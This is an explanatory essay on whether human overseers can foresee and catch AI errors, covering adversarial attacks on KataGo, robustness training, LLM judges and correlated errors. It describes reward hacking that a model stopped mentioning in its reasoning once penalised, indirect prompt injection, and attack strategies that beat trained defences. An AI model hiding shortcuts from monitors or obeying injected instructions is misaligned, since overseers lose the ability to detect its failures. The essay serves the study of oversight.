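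The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and found a different weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so its confidence gives an overseer almost no warning. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, and still won 72% at 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary loses to amateurs because it is bad at ordinary Go.

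Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. People could easily understand it once the adversary had found it. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Other players have used the same attack on several other Go programs. Like the date-stamp errors in the nature reserve example, KataGo's mistake became easy to foresee once someone had discovered the rule.

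### Three attempts to fix it

Because people understood the attack well, it seemed a good test of whether training could remove a known weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo's developer had already begun the first one. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games (0.08% at first) started from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even though KataGo used only 32 search steps per move.

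For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against.

The third defence changed the network's design rather than its training games. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. This might have explained why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, and it won two of three games against professionals.

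They then trained new adversaries against each program. The table gives the adversaries' win rates, with Wang and colleagues' results for the undefended KataGo at the top.

| Program under attack | Type of attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, no defence | cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with practice positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
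| KataGo with practice positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with practice positions, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with practice positions, May 2024 | cyclic, with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo with practice positions, May 2024 | cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, with a small group inside | 4,096 | 59% |
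| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, with an elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The two training defences made KataGo harder to beat, but new adversaries could still beat it. Training each one took between 5% and 26% of the computing power used to train the program it attacked. The May 2024 version was trained on positions from the two adversaries that beat the December version, but another adversary beat it more often than cyclic attacks had beaten the December version. The later adversary may simply have been better, so this doesn't show that the extra training made KataGo worse.

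KataGo also played worse after the nine rounds, losing 66% of games to the undefended version when each used 4,096 search steps. Robust image classifiers similarly lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures.

These win rates are for opponents that trained specifically to beat one program and could consult its network while doing so. They don't measure how often KataGo would blunder against ordinary players, who rarely try to build such positions.

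### What a Go player could have predicted

Tseng and colleagues conclude that an amateur could defend against all these attacks virtually every time. In the cyclic attacks, KataGo could capture the adversary's group inside the ring before losing the ring, and that group has little means of escape. They reached this conclusion by analysing the positions, but it fits the earlier finding that amateurs beat the original adversary.

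However, a person who can make the right move may not know when the program will make the wrong one. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently do much better by taking over some of its decisions. In their definition, an all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over. Without this observer, people would have to anticipate the program's failures, which the researchers consider unrealistic in many cases. Their test therefore shows that the blunders are detectable, but not whether people can foresee them.

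A player who knew about the original cyclic attack might have guessed that new attacks would also use rings. Six of the seven new adversaries that Tseng and colleagues discuss individually did. But five of those six were trained starting from the original adversary or one of its descendants, so it is not surprising that they kept its basic strategy. The other two started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings. One still learned to use them, while the other learned the gift attack.

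In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to recapture one. The adversary arranges the board so that Go's rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. Few people would have thought to check for this mistake, though an amateur could avoid it by not offering the stones.

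Even for rings, a player could not have predicted which ones the trained programs would still mishandle. The cyclic attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences can decide the game for a trained program, even though people find them subtle and the defence hardly gets harder or easier for a human player.

Robustness training may therefore have made KataGo's failures harder to predict in one respect. Before the training, "don't trust KataGo when it has a large ring" was a good rule. Afterwards, KataGo handled many rings correctly, so an overseer following the rule would raise more false alarms and have no simple way to tell the dangerous rings from the safe ones. This is an inference from the kinds of attack that succeeded, since the experiments measured win rates, not players' forecasts.

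More search helped the program against some of the attacks. The adversary with the elongated ring won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. An overseer who could not predict the attack could still have prevented most of those losses by giving the program more search steps.

### Training language models on known bad prompts

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. To make one more robust, developers collect prompts that have led to harmful or misleading replies, and pair each with a reply they would prefer, such as a refusal or a correction. They then train the model on these pairs together with ordinary requests. In a simple form, the objective is

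$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)\sim \mathcal{H}}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)\sim \mathcal{B}}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\big]$$

where *x* is a prompt, *r* the preferred reply and *p*_θ(*r* | *x*) the probability that the model gives that reply. The set 𝓗 holds the known bad prompts and 𝓑 the ordinary requests, and λ sets how much the ordinary requests count. Developers can also look for new prompts that defeat the trained model, add them to 𝓗 and train again, much as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo.

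With images, the perturbation budget defines exactly which changes the model should withstand. Prompts have no equally good measure of distance. Changing one word can reverse a request's meaning, while a complete rewrite can leave it the same. An overseer therefore can't easily tell whether a new prompt is close enough to the training examples for the training to help.

The trained model can fail by giving a bad reply to an unfamiliar prompt or by refusing a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. For example, a model trained to refuse requests for help with poisoning someone might also refuse to tell a dog owner which garden plants are poisonous. This is similar to the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in image classifiers, because the model keeps its answer even though the meaning has changed.

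The dog owner would notice the mistaken refusal at once. Users might also learn to expect such refusals if the model follows a simple rule, such as refusing prompts that contain the word "poison". Bad replies to unfamiliar prompts can be harder to notice. If the model obeys an instruction hidden in a web page it is summarising, the user may see only a plausible summary.

Hidden instructions of this kind are called indirect prompt injections. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had trained its Gemini models to resist them without significantly affecting performance on normal tasks. It also warned that no model is completely immune and that determined attackers might find new weaknesses, so it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. This is much the same result as in Go. The company also uses separate checks on the model's inputs and outputs, and limits on the surrounding system.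 Some of those protections can work against attacks nobody has foreseen.

A few odd refusals would barely change a trained model's overall score on normal tasks, so researchers can learn little from that score about which harmless requests the model refuses. To judge how foreseeable the failures are, they would need to know which prompts fail before and after training, and whether people can identify those prompts.

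Trial-by-trial comparisons between people and robustly trained language models are scarce. A useful experiment would give the same emails, some containing misleading instructions, to people and to two versions of a model, one with robustness training and one without. Researchers could then calculate each version's error consistency with people. A separate group could try to predict each version's mistakes, because people's expectations of language models are often wrong.

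### Penalising the visible sign of a failure

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An overseer who reads it may foresee a mistake even if nothing about the task suggested one. But training can remove signs of the mistake from the reasoning while the model still makes it.

During training, models sometimes find shortcuts, which are ways to get a good grade without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in that reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

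*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Features of the answers that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, so the model was probably still taking shortcuts. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence, though from a single comparison, that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

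If the 26% is the real increase in shortcuts, every 1,000 at the start would become 1,260 by the end. The model mentioned 888 of the original 1,000 and would have mentioned about 801 of the 1,260. An overseer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a fall of about a tenth, while the number the model did not mention had roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459.

Unlike adversarial training, this method also penalised a visible sign of the failure, so the model could reduce the penalty by changing what it wrote. Google cites this case as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The same problem could affect any robustness training that judges success partly by whether a model's reasoning looks suspicious.

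### Errors that change from run to run

A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, which helps explain why some failures in *Humanity's First Exam* came and went between tries. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error of several 2025 models came from this kind of inconsistency. They split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

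Bias is the systematic error, which comes from the model's average answer being wrong. Variance is the error that comes from individual answers differing from that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if every mistake repeats exactly and 1 if all the error comes from inconsistency.

Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions many times. The first always gets the same question wrong and the other nine right. The second has a 90% chance of being right on each question. The calculation below uses squared error, one of the error measures that Hägele and colleagues tried.

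| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Total error over the ten questions | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Part due to variance | 0 | 1.8 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.9 |

Someone who has watched the first model can predict its next mistake with certainty, but even someone who knows the second model perfectly can only say that each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If *p* is the chance of a right answer, the best possible forecast is *p*, and its average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance on a yes-or-no question is 2*p*(1 − *p*), twice that error. The variance in a model's answers therefore limits how well anyone can forecast them, however much experience they have.

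In practice the limit may be slightly less strict. On the science and general-knowledge questions, Hägele and colleagues also varied the worked examples in each prompt. An overseer who can see the prompt might learn which examples lead to errors.

The tasks also included fixing software and answering questions about AI safety, and on most tasks the researchers ran each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but it also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

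The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, so an overseer can't take an unusually long attempt as a sign that the answer is wrong, only that any mistake is less likely to repeat. Questions that take a long time on average are a more useful warning, because models got more of those wrong.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer mistakes overall but were not always more consistent. The share of their error that came from variance fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. An overseer who relies on a larger model for difficult work may therefore see fewer errors but find the remaining ones harder to predict.

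Hägele and colleagues did not compare models with and without robustness training, so we don't know how it affects this split. Robustness training might remove repeated errors first, because developers can find them and add them to the training set. The remaining errors would then be rarer but less predictable. The few games KataGo still lost to adversaries it had trained against could be an example, but a new adversary made it fail consistently again.

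Systematic errors could also return if training rewards the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues expect such errors to dominate in capable models with badly specified goals, but the tasks they studied had clear right answers, so they did not test this. For example, a model might learn to take shortcuts because they earn good grades. Anyone who knew how the grading worked might easily foresee that model's failures.

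An overseer can reduce the random part by asking a model the same question several times and combining the answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers to science questions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. The errors that remain after averaging are mostly the repeatable ones, which people have some chance of learning. Averaging works less well for a model that acts on its own, because the model often can't undo an action and try again.

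## How many errors slip through when model and overseer err alike?

If an overseer and a model each get one case in ten wrong and their errors are unrelated, the overseer will miss a tenth of the model's mistakes. If their errors overlap as much as two people's errors do on the 2021 image benchmark, the overseer will miss almost half.

### Calculating shared errors

Let *m* be the share of cases the model gets wrong, *h* the share the overseer would get wrong working alone, and *b* the share that both get wrong. Both are right on 1 − *m* − *h* + *b* of the cases, so their observed agreement is 1 − *m* − *h* + 2*b*. If their errors were unrelated, *b* would equal *mh*. Putting both versions into the formula for κ and solving for *b* gives

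$$b = mh + \frac{\kappa\,(m+h-2mh)}{2}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that κ measures. The table applies the formula to 1,000 yes-or-no cases in which the model and the overseer are each wrong on 100.

| κ | Model errors the overseer also gets wrong | Correct answers the overseer disputes | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
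| 0 | 10 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 0.18 | 26 | 74 | 3.1% |
| 0.24 | 32 | 68 | 3.7% |
| 0.40 | 46 | 54 | 5.2% |

The two middle κ values roughly match ResNet-50's κ with people before and after adversarial training. In this example, that change would let through five or six more errors per 1,000 cases. Disputes also fall as κ rises, from 180 in the first row to 108 in the last, so a manager who tracked only disputes might conclude that the model had improved.

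These κ values may not apply to an oversight task, because they come from people who briefly saw distorted pictures. Even on those pictures, the share of the network's errors that an average person would also make rose only from 43% to 44%. The formula gives a larger rise because it treats all cases as one group, whereas the benchmark averages κ over many separate conditions, and the training also changed which conditions were hard for the network.

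The number of shared errors depends on the model's accuracy at least as much as on κ. Robust models usually make more errors on ordinary pictures, by 3.5 percentage points in the mildest of Bunzel's comparisons. If the model's error rate rose from 10% to 13.5% while κ rose from 0.18 to 0.24, shared errors would rise from 26 to 38 per 1,000. The extra model errors would account for about half of that increase.

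### When both are wrong but disagree

Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, but when there are more options, the model and the overseer can both be wrong and still disagree, which alerts the overseer to a possible error. Misclassification agreement, which measures how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, therefore matters as well as κ. If it is 60% and κ is 0.24, about 19 of the 32 shared errors would pass unnoticed, and the other 13 would show up as disagreements.

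A dispute is most useful when there is something safe to do next. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that each ran a pair of separately written programs and compared their outputs. When the programs disagreed on the Airbus A310, the slat and flap controls disconnected, and the crew could land using backup procedures. When they disagreed on Swedish railways, the signals turned red. Similarly, the warden of the nature reserve could send a disputed photograph to a specialist. Without such a fallback, a dispute in which both sides are wrong still ends in a wrong answer.

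### When the overseer sees the model's answer first

The formula assumes that the overseer judges each case without seeing the model's answer. But most overseers see the answer first, and some accept it without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. A wrong answer can mislead even people who would have been right on their own, as in Cabrera and colleagues' woodpecker task.

Klein and colleagues introduced copying as an imaginary process to explain κ, but an overseer who defers to the model really does copy. Suppose the overseer accepts the model's answer unchecked in 30% of cases and judges the rest alone, with a κ of 0.18. The combined κ is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.18 = 0.43, and the overseer misses 48% of the model's errors, up from 26% without deferring. This increase is about four times as large as the one from raising κ from 0.18 to 0.24.

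Measuring an overseer's accuracy would not reveal that they were copying the model. An overseer who copies an equally accurate model is still right 90% of the time, and one who copies a more accurate model is right more often. Deferring to the model can therefore be sensible for someone who only wants the right answer, even though it weakens the check. Having overseers record their own answers before seeing the model's would prevent direct copying, but it would require more work.

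Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that people outside the laboratory had absorbed AI errors. The study used 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The site's combined forecasts moved towards what language models would have predicted, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes. After Spiro adjusted for the movement towards the outcomes, the movement towards the models' predictions was not statistically significant.

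This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its second measurement came from early 2023, before the release of the models it used, such as GPT-4o, so no forecaster could have consulted them. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to defer to them.

Spiro's other comparison suggests that people and models can share errors without copying. Before ChatGPT, human forecasts leaned too high or too low on largely the same topics as the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.87). The correlation is based on only five topics, but it would make sense if the models had learned human biases from their training text.

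### Why separately built programs fail together

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. For critical systems, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions at once and taking the majority answer. The calculated benefit depended on the versions failing independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

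$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

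The same reasoning applies to a model and its overseer. Suppose the warden and the model each misidentify 5% of 900 clear photographs and 55% of 100 foggy ones, so each is wrong on 100 of the 1,000. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, they would share about 2 errors on the clear photographs and 30 on the foggy ones, compared with the total of 10 that their overall accuracy suggests. If two judges err independently and are equally likely to be wrong on any given case, κ equals Var(θ) divided by θ̄(1 − θ̄), where θ is the error rate for a case and θ̄ is its average. Here κ is 0.25, about the same as for a robust network and people on the 2021 benchmark. The benchmark's κ leaves out differences like the one between clear and foggy photographs, so the overlap could be larger in everyday work that mixes easy and hard cases.

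Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the effect of uneven difficulty with an invented but plausible example in which no program failed on 99% of inputs and the average program failed on 2 in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion. With the uneven difficulty, reaching that level took 17 programs. Adding programs can even make the majority less reliable if there are inputs that more than half of all programmers handle incorrectly.

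Their model treats all the programmers as coming from one population. A later paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extends it to versions written using deliberately different methods, and finds that this reduces the chance of several failing at once. If two kinds of judge find different cases hard, the formula uses the covariance between their difficulties instead of the variance. A person and an ordinary image classifier, for example, use very different methods. Robustness training that made the same pictures hard for the classifier as for people would raise the covariance, and with it the number of shared errors.

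### The 27-version experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million random cases, and the researchers compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

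Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as others, so hiring experts might not have solved the problem.

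Programs that shared a misunderstanding sometimes failed on different cases. The cosine fault made individual programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but made two or more fail on the same case only eight times. The straight-line fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37. So two judges can share a flawed idea and still catch most of each other's errors, depending on how the rest of their reasoning works.

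The experiment was controversial, and Knight and Leveson later published a reply to critics who favoured multi-version programming. Their original paper had been fairly cautious, and in it they said that extra versions might still help, but less than the theory predicted. They tested only one application, with programs of no more than about 1,000 lines, and did not establish how much of the overlap came from some cases being inherently harder.

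### AI judges and the models they judge

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, because people are slow and expensive. But an AI overseer may have learned from much the same text as the model it checks. Whether the model's errors resemble the overseer's then matters more than whether robustness training makes them more like a person's.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured that resemblance with a variant of κ called CAPA. It has the same form as κ but counts two models as agreeing only if they give the same answer, and it uses the probabilities they assign to each option:

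$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x)$$

Here *D* is the set of questions, *o* runs over the answer options, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' probabilities. For questions with *k* options, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

where *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. Suppose two fully confident models get the same 60 of 100 four-option questions right but choose different wrong answers on the other 40. Their κ is 1, but their CAPA is only 0.32, because an observer would see them disagree on every question they got wrong.

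Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions, without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. The more similar models also tended to be more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%). Using a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee impartial marks.

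*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how shared errors inflate marks. Suppose a judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the model it marks answers 600 correctly. Both are right on 550 and both are wrong on 150, including 90 where they give the same wrong answer. If the judge accepts every answer that matches its own, it passes 640 answers, 40 more than the model got right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves in this way. They underrated more accurate ones, because a judge can't give credit for right answers to questions it gets wrong itself.

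### Learning from a weaker overseer

An overseer can also influence a model by providing the answers it learns from. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model trains on a weaker model's answers, including the mistakes, and often becomes more accurate than the weaker one. Researchers use this as a small-scale test of whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves.

Goel and colleagues ran this training with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The stronger models, which were the students, averaged 75.1% accuracy before training and 82.5% afterwards, while their teachers averaged 79.2%. The students improved more on tasks where their errors differed more from the teacher's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement). Much of this correlation reflected differences in accuracy between student and teacher. Controlling for those differences weakened it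 to −0.35, which was still significant.

One explanation for why weak-to-strong training works is that it brings out knowledge the student already has. To test this, Goel and colleagues trained another copy of each student on the correct answers. On test questions that this copy got wrong and the weak teacher got right, the students trained by the weak teacher still answered 42.2% correctly. They had evidently learned something from their teachers that training on the correct answers had not brought out. The teachers were small language models, so it is uncertain whether people would be equally useful to a strong model. If they would be, a model trained to have the same blind spots as its human teachers would have less to learn from them.

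### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on two public collections of test results. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, whichever company they came from. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

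Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models when they compared each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Many of the models in both studies are now old, but newer ones show the pattern too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This correlation equals κ when two judges have the same error rate, so by the formula above, one of these models would miss about 60% of another's errors, compared with 8% if their errors were unrelated.

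Larger panels of similar judges don't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent judges to which a panel of *n* is equivalent is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on almost none. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

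Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of task. That suggests people's errors overlap less than the models' do, but the comparison favours people. Kohli simulated the panels by drawing answers at random from a pool of 100 people's responses, so the panels don't reflect any one person's consistent habits. Kohli also treated the majority answer from the same pool as the correct one.

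Pairwise figures can understate how often models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that on open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as their pairwise correlations implied. If every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can produce a correct one.

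### Shared difficulty or shared training?

Models may make similar mistakes only because some questions are hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data that Goel, Kim and their colleagues had used. When they also estimated how difficult each question was, most of the excess correlation between models disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

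However, Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the analysis will attribute the shared errors to difficulty. The researchers showed this with OpenAI's models, which appeared unrelated when analysed alone but correlated when other companies' models were included. They conclude that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

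Measuring difficulty another way helps separate the two. Kohli used how much people disagreed, which explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset. Hossain and colleagues used weaker models' errors, and the correlation between the strongest models hardly changed. So these models probably share some weaknesses that neither people nor weaker models have to the same degree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge, but could not determine whether shared training, overly literal reading or unclear marking rules caused this.

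Models can make correlated forecasting errors because the questions are hard, even if the models aren't similar. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is the same for every model, so an event that nobody expected pushes all their errors in the same direction. Even forecasters who chose their probabilities at random would have correlated errors by this measure.

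The cause of shared errors matters for deciding how to address them, though it doesn't change how many a given overseer misses. If a foggy photograph is hard for everyone, replacing the overseer won't help, but a better camera might. If two models make the same mistake because of their training, a person or a very different model may catch it.

### Choosing a different overseer

An overseer whose errors differ more from the model's is not always better, because it may make more errors overall. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of the strongest models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five smaller, freely available models, but the smaller models were wrong about a third of the time. The table uses these figures to estimate the results if each kind of judge checked 1,000 answers from a strong model that gets 80 wrong.

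| Overseer | Overseer's own error rate | Model errors caught | Correct answers disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another strong model | 8% | about 32 | about 32 |
| A smaller model | 34% | about 44 | about 304 |

The smaller model would catch more of the errors but raise almost ten times as many false alarms, which someone would have to sort through. Combining both kinds of judge improved accuracy on only one of two datasets. On the first, a vote among 11 strong and small models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three strong models from different companies. On the second, where the strong models were less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the strong models.

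Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that pairing models from different families also brought little benefit. They used simple classifiers called probes to judge whether claims were true from the internal activity of 15 models. With one type of probe, errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The modest drop in correlation made little difference because shared errors also depended heavily on each model's own error rate.

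Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72," one claim at a time. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It can't reveal cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. Someone still has to check those answers against an outside source.

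## When does foresight outweigh shared errors?

Foresight outweighs shared errors mainly when an overseer can check only some of a model's outputs, or has to act before there is an output to check. If someone checks every output, it matters more that the model's errors differ from human ones. Errors can be both predictable and unlike human ones if they follow a pattern that people can learn.

### When reviews are limited

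A hypothetical model labels 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Before seeing any labels, people flag 200 cases as hard. A reviewer checks the flagged cases first, then picks others at random. If the model's errors are human-like, 60 of them fall among the flagged cases, and the reviewer misses 30% of the errors in the cases they check. If the errors are not human-like, they are spread evenly across the 1,000 cases, so 20 fall among the flagged cases, but the reviewer misses 10%.

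| Cases reviewed | Caught if errors are human-like | Caught if errors fall evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (the flagged ones) | 42 | 18 |
| 400 | 49 | 36 |
| 636 | 57 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 90 |

The human-like model does better until the reviewer can check about 640 cases. The example assumes that all errors do equal harm, that flagging has no downside, and that the reviewer never rejects a correct label. It also assumes that the reviewer misses the same share of errors on hard and easy cases, which is the least realistic assumption.

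Suppose instead that the reviewer misses half of the errors on hard cases and none on easy ones. The overall miss rates are still 30% and 10%, but reviewing the 200 flagged cases now catches only 30 of the human-like model's errors. For the other model, the reviewer would do better to check 200 easy cases instead, which would catch 20 errors. If the reviewer picks the best cases for each model, the human-like model's advantage ends at 400 reviews. If the reviewer misses more than two-thirds of the errors on hard cases, the human-like model has no advantage at any number of reviews.

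A miss rate that high is possible. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people working without AI help gave the wrong answer to 63% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet got wrong. The researchers chose tasks that are difficult for both people and models, so the figure would probably be lower in routine work.

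Foresight is worth much more if the overseer has a better option than checking the hard cases personally. If a specialist who misses only 10% of errors checks the 200 flagged cases, they catch 54 human-like errors, compared with 18 errors from the other model.

### Acting before the model does

Some failures are impossible to undo, so the overseer has to step in early. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person needs four things to do this:

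- causal power, meaning a real ability to change what the system does or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to know when to act and how
- self-control, including the ability to stay attentive
- fitting intentions, meaning that they actually want to reduce the risk

Foresight and detection are both part of epistemic access, but foresight can also support causal power and self-control. Someone with only a split second to override a decision may recognise the error and still be too late. Sterz and colleagues also describe a person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that may be so dull that their mind wanders. A supervisor who knows that the vehicles struggle in fog can slow them down before a fog bank and save their closest attention for it.

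An overseer can also decide not to use a model for certain cases. In the invented example, withholding the 200 hard cases would avoid 60 errors if the model's errors are human-like, but only 20 if they are evenly spread. People would then have to decide those cases, which they also find hard. If they do no better than the model, withholding the cases won't reduce the number of errors.

Sterz and colleagues list other ways to improve oversight. A tool can select which outputs a person reviews, and training can include examples of the system's errors. Both depend on someone knowing where the system fails.

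### What independence adds

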